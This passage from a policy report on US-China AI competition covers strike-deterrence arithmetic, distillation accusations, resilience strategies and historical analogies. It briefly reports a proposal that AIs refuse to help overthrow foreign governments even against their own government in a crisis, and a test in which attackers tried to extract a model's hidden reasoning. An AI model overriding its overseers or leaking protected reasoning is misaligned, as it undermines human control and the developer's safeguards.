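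The rest comes from different estimates of the same few quantities. Suppose that domination by the leader would cost the trailing state 100 and a nuclear war would cost it 500. It believes with probability b that the leader will dominate it, an attack would prevent this with probability w, and the attack would cause a war with probability e. It gains by attacking if

100 × b × w > 500 × e.

The table gives the highest chance of war that would be worth accepting in this invented example.

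| Chance that the leader will dominate (b) | Chance that an attack would prevent it (w) | Highest acceptable chance of war (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 12.6% |
| 30% | 70% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 20% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 1.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues are close to the first row because they expect a sudden leap in capability and think data centres are easy to disable. Mazarr is close to the last row. He expects superintelligence to develop in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single advance gives anyone complete control, and he thinks large attacks are not feasible. The acceptable risk of war differs tenfold between the two rows, even though the governments in both are equally rational and equally afraid of nuclear war. If a government thinks war is coming anyway, only the additional risk counts, so attack looks better in every row.

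According to Mazarr, most reports find that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden and profound strategic defeat. These experts see the competition as gradual and think that how AI is used matters as much as its raw capability. Current evidence supports his account, but Chinese opinion could change quickly if one country's AI made an obvious leap.

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also raises the possibility of American strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI first. In that scenario, the United States is at risk of falling behind. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted how many of the think tank's people have served in government. The newspaper has an interest in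 sounding outraged, but plans that American analysts present as a last resort can still strengthen the belief in Beijing that conflict is inevitable, which is the fourth of Burdette and Demelash's variables.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that data centres are vulnerable, but it does not establish that China would dare to hit one in Virginia, because neither host country has nuclear weapons and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

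RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) uses a game called Breakwater, in which people play the rivals, to study how decision-makers would behave. Players can try to slow each other's progress with cyberattacks, military force or other hostile acts. The designers want to know when players resort to these acts, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results of early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Such games are useful for finding motives and misunderstandings that a formal model leaves out, but they cannot show how likely an attack is, because players do not face the real consequences of starting a war.

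### Reassurance and resilience

A leading state that fears an attack can try to convince its rival that it will not abuse its advantage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also make its policy public, cooperate on dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.

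Such promises would be hard to enforce once the United States had a decisive advantage. Delaney suggests that American developers might make them binding by training their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. But China would have to verify that the rule was in every important model and that nobody could remove it. The United States would also have to accept an AI that disobeyed it in a crisis, and Delaney thinks it may be reluctant to do so.

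In the bargaining example, the trailing state attacks only if its chance of winning a later war falls below one-third. This suggests that the leader can reassure it more reliably, and keep the peace, by leaving it enough power to defend its share. The leader might refrain from building weapons that threaten its rival's nuclear forces, or let the rival stay close behind in AI. Delaney notes that a China whose AI was always nearly as good as America's would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power. Reassuring the rival this way conflicts with the plan of building a long lead in order to slow down safely, because a longer lead gives the rival more to fear.

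Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as the superpowers stabilized their rivalry by protecting their nuclear forces. In the formula above, resilience lowers w, so an attack is worthwhile only if the risk of war is smaller. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersing and duplicating data centres so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

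Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortifying data centres, because a rival may take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Their worry is plausible because hardening an industry takes years, and a rival that saw it was losing its last means of stopping the leader would have a reason to use it while it still could. The danger is smaller if the leader spreads out ordinary data centres to guard against power cuts and storms, and much greater if it buries one enormous project under a mountain.

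Making the trailing state more resilient carries less of this risk. A country with secure power grids, good defences against cyberattacks and nuclear forces that can survive a first strike has less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to attack. A leading state that wanted to avoid sabotage could tolerate these defences, or even help with some of them. It would lose some of its power to coerce its rival, but the rival would be less likely to strike first.

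## Staying out of the race or following at lower cost

A state that can accept coming second has less reason to attack the leader or try to catch up. Most countries are already staying out of the race to build the most capable AI. A government may stay out because it does not believe winning would bring much benefit, cannot afford to compete, expects to get the technology later at lower cost, or has another way to protect itself. The leader's advantage affects the decision differently in each case.

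A government that regards advanced AI as one useful technology among many will not pay extra to have it first. It would stay out of the race even if its developers were level with the leader's, so being behind does not explain its choice. The rival's lead can still draw it into the race if the leader demonstrates something the government thought impossible. Soviet leaders put few resources into an atomic bomb until Hiroshima ended their doubts that one would work.

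Cost keeps many other countries out of the race. American private investment in AI in 2025 was about as large as the annual output of Greece, so Greece could not compete no matter how small the American lead was. The lead matters to such countries only indirectly, because the leader's spending raises the price of keeping up.

A rich state that believes AI is important may still prefer to follow, which requires a leader to copy. It holds back because the gap looks quick and cheap to close, so a longer lead may push it into racing. A longer lead may instead keep out a discouraged rival, which gives up because the gap looks too wide to close.

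A state with nuclear weapons or a powerful ally may feel safe without matching the leader. The lead matters to such a state only if it threatens to make the weapons useless or the ally unreliable.

### When following pays

A follower can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for. Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues measured the saving in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), a study of 48 new products in the American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as developing the original and took about 70 per cent as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original.

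An invented example shows how long a delay a follower should accept. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year to a state for ten years, after which something better replaces it. Developing it independently costs 60. Copying it costs 20 but means waiting *d* years. A state that races has the technology for all ten years and comes first with probability *p*. If it comes second it loses W, the winner's advantage, and a follower always comes second. Racing is then worth

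100 − 60 − (1 − p)W,

and following is worth

10 × (10 − d) − 20 − W.

Following is the better choice if

d < 4 − pW/10.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Longest acceptable delay if the state has an even chance of coming first | Longest acceptable delay if it has one chance in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 40 | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80 | none | 3.2 years |
| 200 | none | 2 years |

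If coming first has no special value, the 40 saved by following makup for a delay of up to four years. A winner's advantage, W, shortens the acceptable delay, but much less for a state that would probably lose the race anyway. A rival's lead therefore makes following more attractive, unless it also slows copying. A state that cannot raise the 60 needed to race can only follow or go without. It should follow if the delay is under eight years, whatever the size of W, because it cannot win W either way.

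The result depends heavily on how quickly the technology goes out of date. A follower that is six months late loses a twentieth of the benefits if they last ten years, but half of them if they last one year. Developers now replace their best AI models several times a year.

A follower also needs some research of its own. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm needs related knowledge to recognise a useful discovery made elsewhere and apply it. A state that dismissed its AI researchers to save money might later be unable to copy the leader's advances cheaply.

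### How knowledge reaches a follower

Published research is the oldest way for a follower to benefit from a leader's work in AI. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and developers everywhere adopted it. The leading American companies now publish much less about their best models, so followers learn more slowly from their papers.

An open-weight model is a finished product that a follower can run and adapt on its own computers. For a country without a strong AI industry, this is probably the cheapest way to follow. But the weights do not reveal the training data or the failed experiments, so they are more useful for applying current AI than for developing the next generation.

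When skilled people move, they bring knowledge that papers leave out. Samuel Slater, who had managed a cotton mill in England, sailed to America in 1789 although British law forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. He rebuilt the spinning machinery largely from memory, and his mill in Rhode Island helped found the American cotton industry. An AI researcher who changes employers can likewise tell the new one which methods failed and how to fix a training run that goes wrong.

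Stealing a model's weights can remove the trailing state's delay almost entirely. Thieves may also take designs or code. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

Distillation requires only access to a stronger model's answers, not a defector or a break-in. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term once meant matching the probabilities the stronger model assigns to each possible output. Developers now use it more loosely for training on synthetic data from a stronger model.

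A distilled model can perform almost as well as the model it was trained to imitate. According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026), DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, was 40 per cent smaller than the Google model it learned from and kept 97 per cent of its performance. In October 2024, OpenAI encouraged its customers to distill its models, but it objects to unauthorised distillation by competitors, which its terms of use generally forbid.

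### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, a follower can start copying a new model almost as soon as the leader sells access to it.

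On 8 September, the American government took up the accusation in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The developers allegedly hid their location behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions to save money. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and greatly reduces the time and money they need to build a leading model.

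The agencies support these claims with lists of the American models each company used and the skills it wanted. Moonshot, for example, supposedly trained Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The lists are specific but don't include the account records or training data an outsider would need to check them, and some of the dates don't fit. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data from systems that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. Later updates to V3 might explain the discrepancy, but the agencies don't mention them.

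The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. The scale shows that Chinese developers wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. DeepSeek also accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count, although that count covers only the use of Claude that Anthropic had detected. The agencies are right that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading, but DeepSeek said when it published the figure that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

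Some evidence of distillation comes from Chinese researchers themselves. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 scientific papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 study, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used another OpenAI model to help turn these into 10,750 examples in two languages, then trained one of Alibaba's models on them. Papers like this show that the practice is common, but they give little indication of how much it has contributed to the best commercial models.

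China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In a memo on the dispute, Fudan University (2026) also treats American policy as an effort to keep access to leading AI aligned with American interests.

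The charge of a double standard has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But the two cases differ somewhat, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic sells access on terms that forbid this use.

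*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation helps less than the Institute for Progress suggests. In its account, developers use distilled data mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces larger gains by having the model attempt tasks with checkable answers and learn from its successes. If distillation became impossible, Chinese developers could pay human experts in China to write the data instead, but this would be slower and more expensive.

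A developer that copies a rival's models to save money could still get ahead by spending the savings on its own research, much as Soviet designers followed their copied atomic bomb with a better one of their own. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," which would be true of a developer that only copied.

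The leader can make distillation harder. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), CISA and other agencies recommended that American companies quietly give suspected distillers worse answers or switch them to weaker models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which simulated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable as training data. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

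A safeguard at one company may only lead distillers to copy another company's models. Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), anonymous sources then claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to OpenAI's models. No public technical evidence supports that claim. Followers can also buy records of other customers' conversations with American models, which is hard for any developer to prevent. In the formula for following, better safeguards raise the cost of copying and lengthen *d*. A state that had been content to follow might respond by spending more on its own research.

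### Adopting what someone else invented

Acquiring a technology is only part of benefiting from it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory, which holds that how widely and quickly a military innovation spreads depends on two requirements. The first, financial intensity, is how much the innovation costs, which is lower if civilian industry already makes much of the equipment. The second, organisational capital, is how readily a military can change its training, careers and doctrine. Horowitz expects organisations to adapt most easily if they are young, experiment a lot and do not define themselves by one way of doing things.

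| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | It spreads quickly and the first user soon loses its advantage | Flexible newcomers gain on older organisations, as with suicide bombing |
| **High cost** | Rich states adopt it, as with nuclear weapons | Few states adopt it and the first users keep their advantage, as with aircraft carriers |

In Horowitz's theory, staying out is a normal response to a new weapon. States that cannot meet the requirements for adopting it can ally with a state that has it, look for a way to counter it, or become neutral.

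Training a leading AI model is extremely expensive, while running an open-weight one is fairly cheap. Using AI well in an army may also require new ways of making decisions, which money alone cannot buy. A state that trails in building AI could therefore still be better at using it in war. Britain introduced the tank in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated Britain and France on the continent with fewer and often weaker tanks, largely because it had learned to use them together with radios and aircraft.

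Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or AI, matters mainly through its slow spread into many industries, whereas many historians explain a country's rise by its dominance of a new industry. In his account, the country with enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to each industry gains most, even if another country makes more of the breakthroughs.

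His best example is the decades before the First World War. Germany led in chemistry, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States was weaker in advanced science, but it trained many mechanical engineers and used standardised machine tools across its factories. The United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. America also had a huge market and abundant natural resources, so skills were not the only cause. Still, the case makes it doubtful that a state must invent the best AI to gain the most from it.

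Ding later described the AI competition as a sprint to a sufficiently advanced system followed by a marathon to spread it through the economy. Jackson (2026) adds in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that accidents and misuse will slow the competitors down. Jackson expects harmful AI incidents to become common because companies are putting unpredictable systems into complicated networks where failures spread. A country that adopts AI later but manages these risks better could therefore end up ahead.

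Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. The early adopter loses 40 a year to accidents and disruption, while a country that starts two years later loses only 20. When the early adopter has used AI for *t* years, it has gained 60t and the late adopter has gained 80 × (t − 2), so the late adopter catches up at eight years and then pulls ahead. If the late adopter managed risk no better than the early one, it would never catch up. Jackson's argument therefore requires the late adopter to use its extra time to learn from other countries' accidents.

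### If a late start cannot be recovered

The main objection to following is that AI may improve itself. If AI does most AI research, the leader's current system will help to build the next one, and a delay that does little harm today could become decisive. Electricity did not speed up its own development in this way, and factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

A simple model shows how. If capability grows at a steady percentage rate, a follower that stays six months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. But suppose growth itself keeps speeding up, so that the leader's capability is

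1 / (T − t),

where *t* is the date in months and T is the date at which the formula would give infinite capability. A follower six months behind has 1/(T − t + 6), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

1 + 6/(T − t).

The follower does not slow down and stays six months behind the leader throughout. Even so, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower a year before T, twice as capable six months before T, and seven times as capable one month before T.

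Shortages of chips or slow experiments would eventually stop this growth. The follower could then catch up, unless the leader had used its temporary superiority to prevent it. The leader might also keep its best systems in-house, so the follower would have nothing to distill just when copying was most valuable. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

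Mazarr replies that even very capable AI would take years to turn its ideas into power, because people must test discoveries and build factories. He also thinks that biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. These limits make an overwhelming advantage in every field less likely, but they are less reassuring about cyberattacks, which need no factories. A follower that takes the objection seriously does not have to race at once, but it must be able to start early enough for racing to help.

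### Sweden's decision not to build the bomb

Sweden followed a policy of this kind on nuclear weapons for about a decade. It was neutral, close to the Soviet Union and rich in uranium. Its defence research institute began studying atomic bombs in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to acquire them. The officers who agreed with him wanted small weapons to use against an invasion fleet or the ports it sailed from, and did not expect to match the Soviet arsenal.

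The governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb, and the party's women's federation campaigned against it. In 1958 the government put off the decision. It allowed research on protecting Sweden from nuclear attack, and defined that research broadly enough to include much of what a weapon designer would need to know. Sweden also kept developing natural-uranium reactors that could have supplied plutonium. This policy of keeping its "freedom of action" shortened the time Sweden would have needed to build a bomb if its situation got worse.

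The case for a Swedish bomb weakened in the 1960s. A nuclear programme would have competed for money with Sweden's air force, which was one of the strongest in Europe. Military planners also came to think that a few Swedish bombs might attract a Soviet nuclear strike instead of preventing one. They expected any Soviet attack on Sweden to be part of a wider war with NATO, in which the Soviet Union could spare only some of its forces to fight Sweden. Many of them also privately counted on American help. The United States opposed a Swedish bomb and sold Sweden nuclear technology on condition that it was used for peaceful purposes. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

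Sweden understood the value of a nuclear bomb well and probably had the skill to build one. Cost and alternative protection better explain why it chose not to. The Soviet lead was the reason Sweden wanted a bomb, but it also made a small arsenal look dangerous to own. Domestic opposition had little to do with the Soviet lead.

Sweden lost little by waiting because a nuclear bomb built in 1970 would have been about as useful as one built in 1960. If AI improves itself, a country that would need two years to develop its own may lose the chance before its government sees the need. A middle-sized country today also needs an ally that will share its AI or protect the country from a rival's. An ally that relies on a few private companies for its AI may find it harder to keep a promise to do either.

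### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme, called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers and interceptors in space. The Soviet Union was behind in computers and sensors, and it feared that even an imperfect American shield might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

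The Soviet government could build its own missile shield or make sure its missiles could get through the American one. A group of scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov argued for the second option. They expected countermeasures to cost a small fraction of what the shield would. Decoys could confuse the shield, faster-burning rockets would give its lasers less time to strike, and weapons on the ground could attack its satellites.

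Decoys can let an attacker overcome a missile defence more cheaply than the defender can expand it. Suppose a defender has 1,000 interceptors, each able to destroy one object, and the attacker launches 1,000 warheads. The defence could in principle stop them all. If the attacker adds 9,000 decoys that the defence cannot tell from warheads, the interceptors will hit only about 100 warheads and about 900 will get through. The defender would need 9,000 more interceptors to stop them all. If a decoy costs a hundredth as much as an interceptor, the attacker's 9,000 decoys cost only as much as 90 interceptors. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze accepted this logic in 1985, when he said that the United States should deploy a defence only if adding to it was cheaper than adding the means to overcome it.

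Soviet policy was less consistent than the scientists' advice. For *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined records kept by a Soviet official. He found that in 1985 the government approved a large set of missile-defence and space-weapon projects, many of which the design bureaus had wanted before Reagan's speech. Few got far. By about 1987 Soviet leaders had become less worried about SDI, and countermeasures such as those later fitted to the Topol-M missile looked sufficient. The Soviet Union therefore sped up somewhat at first and settled on cheaper countermeasures later, when money was short and the American project was in difficulty.

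SDI is a good example of a trailing state protecting itself without catching up, but nobody tested the countermeasures against a working shield, because the United States never built one. The Soviet Union also had an unusually easy task. It only had to be sure that some warheads would reach their targets, which did not require matching American technology or even winning a war.

James Fearon applies the same reasoning to AI in a paper for RAND's collection on the AGI race. He argues that a nuclear state could use decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering a warhead to defeat an AI-assisted first strike, so even a much richer and better-armed state could not safely invade it. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological weapons or undermine societies from within, and a nuclear arsenal offers little protection against either.

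### Preparing for a rival's success

Frelinger and Mueller turn this thinking into a strategy they call AGI Rideout. The United States would prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever built it first and however long it took, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that a rival's AI made possible. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster and keep as many options open as possible.

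Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the leading state, which could keep developing AI under their strategy, Rideout. The strategy is more like insurance against losing the race than a decision to stay out of it. Much of it could suit a trailing state even better, since such a state should expect its rival to succeed. Mazarr's similar proposal combines resilience with enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Few countries could afford that investment, but many could protect their power grids, hospitals and military networks.

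The most detailed public criticism of Rideout comes from an anonymous blog, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026). According to this review, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for new threats, describe the strategy as relatively cheap, and expect that fast followers can catch up. The reviewer doubts that it would be cheap, because spare data centres, stronger defences and new agencies all cost money and could slow American developers down. This objection is reasonable, but the strategy's cost should be compared with that of an all-out race.

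The reviewer also sees a contradiction in Rideout's reliance on intelligence. Frelinger and Mueller reportedly criticise Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for assuming that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI, yet they want a new centre to detect dangerous uses of AI in time to respond. But mistakes are more dangerous under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a government that bombs a data centre in the false belief that its rival is about to build AGI may start a war. If it repairs its own computers because it wrongly thinks the rival has a new cyberweapon, it only wastes some money.

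Self-improving AI is a more serious problem for the strategy, as the reviewer argues. Soviet engineers had years to answer SDI, and they knew roughly what the United States was trying to build. Suppose instead that a rival's AI produces a dangerous new capability once a year and the defender needs three months to counter each one. The defender is exposed for a quarter of the time. If the rival produces one every two months and the defender can work on only one at a time, the defender is always exposed and its backlog keeps growing. It could keep up by using AI to design the countermeasures, but a trailing state might have to rejoin the race to get AI good enough for the job.

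## How China has responded to the American lead

China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017. Each rise in Chinese effort since 2016 could be a reaction to the American lead, but it could also have other causes. American export controls gave China a separate reason to build its own chips and models, and it would have wanted a large AI industry for economic growth even without a rival.

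### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018).

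The plan admits that China was behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and advanced chips. It set these goals:

| By | China's position in AI | Output of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | level with the world's most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | ahead in some areas | 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | the world's main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan |

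Two months is too short to write a national strategy, and the government had already put AI in its five-year plan of March 2016. It made similar plans for electric cars and robots. At the time, it was especially interested in facial recognition for surveillance, according to Wall Street Journal reporting republished in Hindustan Times' *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*. The pursuit of growth and surveillance therefore explains most of the plan. AlphaGo probably persuaded officials to take AI more seriously, but mainly by showing what the technology could do.

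Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that public bodies in China spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018. This was less than the tens of billions that some commentators had assumed, and it did not look like a crash programme.

### Chip controls and ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and of the tools for making advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days later. China therefore learned at nearly the same time that it could no longer buy the best hardware and that it was behind in language models, so its responses to the two are hard to separate.

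The Chinese government first responded to ChatGPT with caution. It restricted deepfakes, then made rules for what people could type into generative AI and what the models could answer. At one point a company had to prepare as many as 70,000 questions to test a model before releasing it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen leaders, said that China should attach importance to developing AGI, but also to preventing its risks. A government that believed it was racing for AGI would probably not have started by slowing its own developers.

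Chinese companies rushed to buy American chips after ChatGPT increased their demand for them, because the United States was threatening to tighten its export controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly a slower version that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls. The United States banned sales of that version to China in October 2023.

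### The pressure of spring 2024

The clearest evidence that China sped up because it was behind comes from early 2024. Many Chinese companies were then building on Llama, a free model from the American company Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported that ten government agencies called one leading Chinese AI company in one month to urge it to develop Chinese models.

Regulators also let companies with good records skip reviews of their training data, and made it easier to rent computing power abroad. More than a dozen local governments offered researchers subsidised time in state-run data centres, some of which held restricted American chips bought through resellers. Officials assembled public data sets for training and helped start-ups raise money.

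The Journal attributes the change in policy partly to Chinese leaders' frustration that American companies dominated the technology. It also reports that the tighter export controls of late 2023 convinced officials that developers needed more help. Much of this account relies on anonymous sources, and none of it shows how much the American lead would have changed Beijing's policy if the United States had kept selling chips.

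When regulators loosened the rules, they mostly relaxed tests of what models said, particularly about politics. Dropping some of these tests did little to increase the risk that anyone would lose control of an AI, so the change is a weak example of a trailing state trading safety for speed.

### DeepSeek and the investment of 2025

China's breakthrough came from a company that had received little state support. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for most of its work with profits from his hedge fund. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the underlying model on 2,048 of the slower Nvidia chips that the United States had since banned from sale to China.

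The state increased its support after this success. Premier Li Qiang told officials that China "finally has a model it can be proud of". In February President Xi Jinping met Liang and other technology executives and told them to concentrate on AI. A week later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade.

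The timing fits Vickers's research race better than Richardson's original equations, because in Vickers's model a follower tries harder as it closes the gap. This is not proof, because DeepSeek's success did more than narrow the gap. It also showed investors that a Chinese model could attract customers around the world. Beijing also had a new reason to worry, because the day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres.

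### AI Plus, superintelligence and the five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council published detailed guidelines for "AI Plus", a policy of using AI throughout the economy. They set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A shrinking workforce and a long property slump gave China good reasons to want higher productivity. AI Plus sets goals for using AI rather than for having the best model, so growth policy explains it better than the American lead does.

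A month later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a much more ambitious aim. He called AGI a starting point and artificial superintelligence the goal, and said AI would eventually improve itself. He also said Alibaba would add to its 380 billion yuan investment plan, and that by 2032 its cloud data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022. Wu was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud customers, so his speech was partly a sales pitch. Still, the speech is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody in China is trying to build superintelligence. Alibaba's American competitors had similar goals, and it had commercial reasons to match them whatever Beijing wanted.

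In its guidelines for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, the Party called for AI Plus across the economy and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies that China has trouble buying. The call for extraordinary measures is mostly a response to export controls. The government also plans to link hundreds of data centres into a shared pool of computing power by 2028, which would let it make better use of scarce chips. It is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the power grid as well.

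### Chinese and American spending

Estimates that count spending by governments and large companies show a smaller American advantage than the 20-fold one in private investment.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in 2025 | $84–98 billion on AI, as estimated by Bank of America | about $320 billion, as planned by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta |
| Growth from 2024 | up to 48 per cent | about 39 per cent |
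| One large company's plan | Alibaba, about $18 billion a year | Microsoft, about $80 billion in a year |

The United States was therefore spending more than three times as much as China, not twenty times as much. The comparison is rough because the American total includes Amazon's warehouses but leaves out smaller companies. Bank of America expected the Chinese government to provide more than half of China's total. In the United States, private investors provided most of the money, including $104 billion for AI start-ups in the first half of 2025 alone.

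Spending grew at similar rates in both countries, as one would expect if both were responding mainly to the same opportunity, though a single year of growth cannot rule out a Chinese effort to catch up. China spent too little to match American computing power soon, and a government determined to be first at any cost could have spent more. Shortages may partly explain the low spending, because money is less useful to a buyer who cannot get the best chips.

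### Whether export controls slowed China

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began, and that by July 2026 it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, and based this claim partly on a new Alibaba model. Independent tests in 2026 put the lead at about six months. Even by that estimate, China closed most of the gap while the controls were in force. The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* had already reported in December 2024 that experts considered the best Chinese models equal to American ones.

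The controls may still have had an effect, since China might have caught up completely without them. Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. In late 2025 DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. He said OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research, while his team needed most of its chips to serve customers.

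The controls also left China with access to advanced chips. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 A100s before the rules took effect, and for a year Nvidia could sell China a chip that was only slightly worse for training. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The early controls are therefore a poor test of what strict ones would do.

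### Whether export controls spurred Chinese chipmaking

China was trying to make its own chips long before the United States imposed export controls in 2022. It set up a national chip fund with 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second with 204 billion in 2019 and a third with 344 billion in 2024. The larger increase came with the third fund, which is consistent with a response to the controls. But the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, so even the second fund was partly a reaction to American pressure.

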